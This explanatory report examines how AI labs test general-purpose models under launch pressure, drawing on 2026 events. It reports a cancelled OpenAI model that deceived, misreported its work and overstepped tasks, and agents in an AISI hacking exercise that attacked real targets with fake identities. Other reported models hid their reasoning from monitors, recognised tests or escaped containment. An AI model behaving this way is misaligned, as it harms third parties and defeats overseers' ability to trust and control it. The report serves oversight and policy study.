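In the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

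According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also extended its automatic monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI slowed down without its main competitor, Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had maintained days earlier that its safeguards were strong enough for it to carry on at the same pace.

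OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September and planned to open it to paying customers within days (Axios, 2026, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Less than four weeks later, it cancelled the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't accurately report what it had and hadn't done, according to Kobie (2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). It also went beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off, because a model trained to stay within its instructions may become lazy and give up when it meets an obstacle.

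This is good evidence that test results can stop a planned launch even in a very competitive market. Deception was also among the faults OpenAI had mostly just tracked in early 2025, so its promise after the flattery update seems to have had some effect.

Cancelling may have been easier for OpenAI than it appears. The company had released three other GPT-6 models that month, so its customers already had something new. It also had a reputation to repair after its agents breached an Australian health statistics site and US government websites. The decision is still welcome, but OpenAI might decide differently if it had no other recent model to sell.

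Researchers who spoke to the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, mostly approved of OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. In the centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said outsiders need a way to learn how companies make such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily remove the underlying fault. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that testing agents one at a time can't always predict how they will behave in groups.

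### Employees' fears and a delayed training run

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

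Two dozen sources are a lot, but they are anonymous, and they mostly fear a future decision. None of the reported testimony describes a company cutting a test short. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back models they could presumably have sold. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which the break-in at Hugging Face had already shown.

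Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need in order to copy the model. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also paused model launches. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones.

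Anthropic had therefore chosen to slow down nine months after giving up its promise to do so, and it could end the delay whenever it liked. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the company sacrificed by slowing down. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training in the meantime. Another commenter pointed out that the company was making other sacrifices too, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

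The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said the essay in which Amodei announced the delay was a step in the right direction but didn't go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the group argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

### What the dates measure

These are the periods that companies or testers have given for the models discussed here, along with some notable gaps.

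| Model | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | Safety testing |
| o3 (April 2025) | Days | Testers' time with the model, according to unnamed sources |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Not stated | OpenAI published no safety report at launch |
| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | Not stated | OpenAI listed the tests but not their length |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 27 days | Time from OpenAI's warning about hacking to the first release |
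| GPT-6.1 Astra (cancelled September 2026) | Not stated | OpenAI withheld the model after internal tests |
| Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Delay before pretraining |
| Anthropic's later frontier models | 14 days | Wait between training and use in research on new capabilities |

Only the figures for GPT-4 and o3 measure testing time, and both are OpenAI models. The figures support the claim that OpenAI gave testers much less time in 2025 than in 2022 and 2023, but they don't show what happened across the industry or whether the trend continued. The 27 days for Astra don't measure testing time, because OpenAI had started testing before it issued the warning. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra lists many tests but doesn't say how long they took.

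A company can leave a gap in the data by how it classifies a model. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a separate safety report because it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The model may well have been less dangerous than o3, but without a report, outsiders couldn't see which tests OpenAI had used to classify it.

Even complete dates would be a poor measure of testing. Fifty people working for two weeks put in as many hours as five people working for 20 weeks. The smaller team may learn more, because it can use the results of one week's attacks to plan the next. But it may also spend some of its 20 weeks waiting for engineers to fix a fault.

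Testing just before launch is also becoming a smaller part of all testing. Since August 2026, OpenAI has required evidence of good conduct throughout training. Suppose one developer tests a model weekly during four months of training and then for ten days at the end, while another tests only after training, for six weeks. The second developer has the longer test before release, but the first has many more chances to notice a fault while it is still easy to correct. Early results can't replace a test of the final version, though, because later training may have changed the model.

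Frequent updates make the dates even harder to interpret. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a figure for the original model is weak evidence about the version people were using by the following spring.

An outsider comparing two launches would need to know how many hours testers spent, which version they had, whether they could switch off the safeguards, and which results would have stopped the release. It also matters how many days the developer had to fix problems between the last result and the launch, and the complaint about o3 is most serious on this point.

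## Which lessons carry over to general-purpose models

Many of the documented cases involve a product with one job, and some of their lessons may not apply to a model that people use for almost anything. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) asked what AI developers could learn from computer security about openness. They set out what the two fields have in common and then where AI differs, an approach that also works for testing.

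### The argument from narrow systems

The case for expecting the same trouble with general-purpose models has four premises.

1. Launch pressure weakened the testing of narrow AI systems.
2. The cause was the developers' incentives, not something peculiar to cars, scanners or hiring.
3. Developers of general-purpose models face the same incentives.
4. Testing does the same work for general-purpose models as for narrow systems.

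The evidence that pressure weakened testing is weaker than the argument requires. Google's Bard is the only AI case with good evidence that a rival's product led to weaker testing, and Bard was a chatbot built on a large language model, so it was hardly a narrow system. But this also makes Bard direct evidence about general-purpose models, because Google launched it after a negative evaluation while racing a competitor. Competition also weakened checks in structural biology and in the development of the Boeing 737 MAX, two areas with little in common. These cases support the claim that pressure sometimes weakens testing, but nobody has shown that it usually does.

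Incentives explain much of why industries behave so differently even when they all have plenty of competition. Aircraft makers have been slow to adopt AI, while some hiring vendors apparently never ran checks that would have taken a day. A person hit by a car can sue, whereas an applicant wrongly rejected by a program seldom finds out, so the car's developer bears more of the harm. Incentives don't explain everything, though. The Tessa chatbot probably went untested after its upgrade because nobody was sure whose job it was. Competition is therefore only part of the lesson that carries over, which is that developers tend to test too little when delay is expensive, other people bear most of the harm and nobody requires the test.

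Developers of general-purpose models may not have the same incentives to cut corners. They have recently held back some models, and they have good commercial reasons to want well-behaved ones. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the labs have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to stop their models from taking unauthorised actions. But a company gains more from fixing faults its customers notice than from preventing harm to strangers.

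In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks. They saw the same mismatch between who is most vulnerable (users and the public) and who is most responsible for acting (developers and governments). They also ranked competition that leads to unsafe releases among the most severe risks. If companies and governments took no new precautions, they put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6%, with an uncertainty range of 12.0% to 21.6%. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. These figures summarise opinions, and the experts had no past catastrophes of this kind to count, but they support the claim that the incentives are similar in kind, even if the stakes are larger.

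The premise about what testing does is the weakest. Testing a head-scan program gives an estimate of how often it will fail at a known job, and a statistician can calculate how much precision the developer loses by halving the number of scans. Nobody can list all the jobs of a general-purpose model, so no test yields a single failure rate and nobody can say how much a developer loses by cutting a month of testing. Tests still affect launches, as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows. The argument therefore gives us reason to expect too little testing under pressure, but we can't use it to predict how much harm will follow.

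### Where general-purpose models differ

Test drivers can cover the streets that a robotaxi will use, but developers can't test a general-purpose model on every task it will be given, because users keep finding new ones. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 trials, spread evenly over 500 kinds of task, without a failure. That is only 20 trials of each kind, so the failure rate on any one kind could still be as high as about 14%. The trials put no bound on the failure rate for kinds of task that weren't included.

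New general-purpose models also reach many people much faster. Waymo took years to build its fleet, whereas 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI released the update that made it flatter them. Even a first release to 1% of those users would have reached 5 million people.

Unlike a car's brakes, a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research. AISI reported that neither attempted sabotage unprompted, but it could not rule out that they behaved well because they were aware of the evaluation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real jobs but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers will measure a rate of 0.1%, and running more of the same tests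 won't correct the error.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, as OpenAI did with its flattering update, but cannot recall published weights, and anyone who has a copy can remove the safeguards. Monitoring and repairing a hosted model after release can make up for some missing tests. Problems in published weights need to be found and fixed before release, so the case for delaying the release to finish testing is stronger.

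A general-purpose model can also do damage before launch. A hiring program can't reject anyone while it is still on its developer's test computers, but staff at an AI company give unreleased models real work and access to real systems. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examine this risk by testing models in the role of research assistants inside an AI laboratory. In the simple launch model, harm begins only at launch, so a longer test always leaves the public safer. But if each month of testing carries its own risk, a longer test may do more harm than it prevents unless the testers contain the AI model.

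### When the test itself does harm

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI had been giving AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Some agents had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped the exercise within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

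AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent. This makes the 21% figure a shaky estimate even for this exercise, and it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

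AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access to measure the full extent of the agents' abilities. Both choices were common practice. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities grew. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to treat going beyond the task as the only way to succeed. But agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had everything they needed.

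AISI researchers later recreated the exercise in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The usual worry about models that recognise tests is that their good behaviour may not last, but a model that treats real people as simulated may also hurt them during a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

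Researchers disagree about how much to blame the model. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Hobbhahn is more concerned that models from several developers have chosen routes that nobody authorised. Testers have the same duty on either view. AISI (2026) concluded in a follow-up that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

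AISI did not cut a corner as defined for companies, because it had no product to launch and there is no published evidence that it left out the monitoring to save time. Its account fits drift better, since AISI kept a practice that had seemed safe with weaker models. But as in Uber's incident, testers switched off a safeguard for a technical reason, failed to watch closely enough, and endangered people who had no part in the test.

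Companies have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. Meta disclosed a similar error. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, found their own way out of containment before they broke into Hugging Face. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the failures differed but had one thing in common: "You just don't test without monitoring."

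Testers need to protect the public before they start, as a company should before it puts a test car on the road. AISI now requires a reason each time it grants internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens and checks that a task can be solved in the intended way. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

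The law's requirements are less clear. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in the companies' own testing. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission says it is still assessing the companies' replies.

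The EU's AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers think the exemption covers these tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, the EU could penalise a company for releasing a dangerous model but not for harm it causes while testing one. Some road-testing rules, such as California's permits for self-driving cars, do cover testing.

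### Lessons from the earlier cases

The rule against removing a safeguard to improve the user's experience applies fully to general-purpose models. A developer shouldn't loosen a safeguard because users like the result, without measuring what the safeguard was preventing. OpenAI came close to this mistake with its flattering update, which users in the A/B test seemed to prefer. Developers don't have to keep every filter forever, since a model that refuses harmless requests is a worse product and no safer. But before they remove a safeguard, they should show that the model is safe without it or that a replacement works.

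Uber's experience shows the risk of relying on a lone operator. That warning applies to general-purpose models too, but adding a second person won't solve the problem. If 1,000 agents each take 100 actions an hour and a person can check 200, checking everything would take 500 people. Developers therefore need automatic monitors to choose which actions people review, and firm limits on what the agents can access. Monitors can fail too, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model's invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. At AISI, general security monitoring raised the alarm, but the project's own maintainer rejected the code.

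The lesson about heeding staff warnings carries over fully. Warnings about general-purpose models deserve at least as much weight as those at Google and Microsoft did, because no complete test of such a model exists. Even if the warnings are vague, a company can keep records to learn how well they predict bad launches. Suppose testers expressed unease before six of a company's last ten bad launches and before six of its 30 good ones. Half of the 12 launches with a warning went badly, compared with four of the 28 without one, or 14%. A tester's unease would then be a good reason to look further, even if nobody could yet say what was wrong.

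Such records are useful only if someone has the power to act on them. Frimpong describes how ethics teams can end up purely advisory, with too little time to review a product and no way to challenge the decision to launch it. The account, which compares four companies' public documents and reported controversies, is plausible but doesn't show how often the problem occurs. A sensible procedure is to require a written answer to each warning before launch and to check afterwards who was right.

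The lesson that developers should not infer a model is safe because it resembles an earlier one also carries over fully. Makers of medical devices can often point to specific differences between a new device and its predicate, but more training can change a general-purpose model's behaviour in ways that nobody chose. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by refusing to help with safety research much less often, but it also continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6.

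In the July exercise, AISI had 44 clean runs with five models other than Mythos 5. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%. A prediction of Mythos 5's behavior based on it would have been badly wrong. Permissions need retesting with each new version of a model, since internet access that was safe for one version may be dangerous for the next.

Expansion in steps carries over to hosted models, where a developer can gradually increase what the model is allowed to do as well as the number of users. The model can start by only answering questions, then read files, then change them, and only later work for hours unsupervised. Use by the developer's own staff should be the first step and have its own conditions for stopping. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it can expand in steps only before publication. It can offer the model through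 its own servers first and learn from that, but it can't publish the weights gradually or reverse their publication.

The need to report incidents carries over fully, but developers of general-purpose models also have to look for them. Other drivers, passengers and police usually notice when a robotaxi crashes, but an agent's misconduct may sit unread in a log. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, and found it only in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

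In October, Anthropic revealed that another of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company told the authorities months after the events, apparently because it had only just found them in its logs. The White House then ordered leading AI companies to disclose any known incidents of this kind immediately. The order's weakness is that it doesn't cover incidents a company has missed because it never searched its logs.

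Reports can also help an attacker if they reveal a flaw that nobody has fixed. Computer security has a well-tried way to handle this, which Hall and colleagues call coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the affected party privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. AISI did something similar when it notified the software platform involved before publishing its report.

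### Slowing down together

A developer in a hurry may ignore these lessons. In the simple launch model, three changes can each halve the harm left at launch: halving the cost of delay, doubling the share of the harm that the developer bears, and doubling the speed of testing. The effects multiply, so making all three changes would reduce the harm from the rushed launch in the earlier example from 160 to 20.

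An agreement to wait makes delay less damaging to each developer, because no member loses customers to another that carried on. In September 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing an industry body that would set common safety standards, according to a report in The Information that International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) summarises. The body could set checkpoints that developers would have to pass as their models became more capable. Amodei has proposed something similar, with audits and other tests tied to each level of capability. A shared written standard would also let outsiders judge a launch against something other than the company's own policy, which the company can change.

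An agreement protects its members only from competition with each other. If three companies wait two months and a fourth with a similar model does not, the three still lose customers to the fourth. Members also need a way to check that none of them is secretly speeding up, and competition law limits what rivals can agree. A treaty could bind more companies but would be politically difficult. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU supports the idea, but the United States opposes international regulation.

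Fear of a shared disaster could still keep companies cooperating, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. *Going faster will only slow AI down*, a 2026 opinion column in The Straits Times, warns that a disaster could set off a public backlash and excessive regulation.

### Making developers pay

Liability works whether a company is rushing to beat rivals or to meet an executive's deadline, while an agreement among rivals addresses only the first. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The law professor Ryan Calo argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that this can push companies towards stronger testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior of Drexel University adds that a court doesn't always need to understand the software. If a driverless car runs a red light, the court may infer fault from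 that alone.

Negligence law works less well where the whole industry tests too little, because a company can defend itself by pointing to common practice. That defence failed in an old shipping case cited in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). The court held a defendant liable for not having a working radio receiver, even though many others had none either, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. But LawAI, a legal research group, expects courts to ask only whether an AI company followed established safety practices, and probably not whether it should have built or released the model at all.

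Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took every precaution, as the owner of a tiger does in many places. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for treating the development of the most advanced models in the same way, as an abnormally dangerous activity. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a model law for US states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), which would apply the rule to catastrophic harm. In a summary of the case for it, Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few laboratories hold the evidence, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies, which can't test or repair the model.

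One drawback Kahn lists is that strict liability might not work, partly because no company can pay more than it has. If a disaster did $500 billion of damage and the developer could pay only $50 billion, it would cover at most 10% of the harm, regardless of its legal liability. LawAI suggests that developers should also face consequences for smaller harms that show a catastrophe was reasonably likely. That would help because a company could afford to pay for these smaller harms and would have a reason to avoid more of them.

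Kahn also warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A developer that publishes its weights can't monitor or correct how others use them, so its only sure protection is not to publish. That would be a loss if the model is harmless, but it might be the right result if the weights are dangerous. His other concern is that AI companies might move into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for a customer's mistakes may prefer to sell the finished service itself.

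The most common objection to strict liability is that it would hold back innovation. LawAI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply is incomplete, because Choi and colleagues' model shows that full liability can also deter worthwhile launches. The objection is weaker for catastrophic harm, since few products would be worth a serious chance of causing it.

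Liability may also discourage developers from looking for dangers. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability after the event inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. A company that looks hard for faults, for instance, creates documents that a plaintiff can use against it. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation before release, in which a government body or neutral experts make sure that developers are investigating properly.

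Some proposals would reduce liability instead. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from lawsuits over the most severe harms if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would require more of developers in return for protection. They could volunteer for certification by private bodies under government oversight, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse.

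In the simple launch model, a deal that halves the developer's share of the harm must also double the speed of testing to leave the public no worse off. A strict certifier might achieve that by requiring better tests, but a duty to publish a report probably would not, because a company can accurately report a weak test.

### Better tests, and the power to demand them

Of the three levers, only better testing can make a launch both earlier and safer. For general-purpose models, better testing means realistic tests that a model can't easily recognise as tests, outside experts with enough access, and secure places to run dangerous exercises. An Anthropic spokesperson told Scientific American that the field needs stronger shared standards for such places. Companies have some reason to pay for this themselves, but a regulator can also require it.

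The EU has gone furthest in regulating general-purpose models. The European Commission says that since August 2025, developers of the most advanced models have had to notify it of those models and to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society at large. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Commission can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code.

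These powers could affect all three levers. An evaluation by outside experts can improve the tests, a fine makes the developer bear more of the harm, and a rule that applies to every company selling in Europe reduces the advantage of rushing. The fine alone may be too small to discourage rushing. A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of sales. If delaying a new model costs a company 10% of its sales for as long as the delay lasts, a guaranteed fine would outweigh the sales lost in a delay of up to about 110 days, but a 10% chance of a fine would outweigh only about 11 days of delay. An order to correct the model could cost the company more than the fine.

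General-purpose models face enforcement in the EU before narrow systems do. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules are postponed to August 2028. A European employer could therefore be using a badly tested hiring program that faces weaker AI rules than the language model inside it.

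The United States has relied much more on voluntary cooperation. Kahn writes that the October order to disclose incidents was the closest the Trump administration had come to requiring anything of AI companies, although the administration had implied that it might restrict releases by companies that refused to cooperate. Some states have gone further. In 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Neither the order nor the California law sets a minimum amount of testing, so a US developer can still decide how long to test a model before launch.
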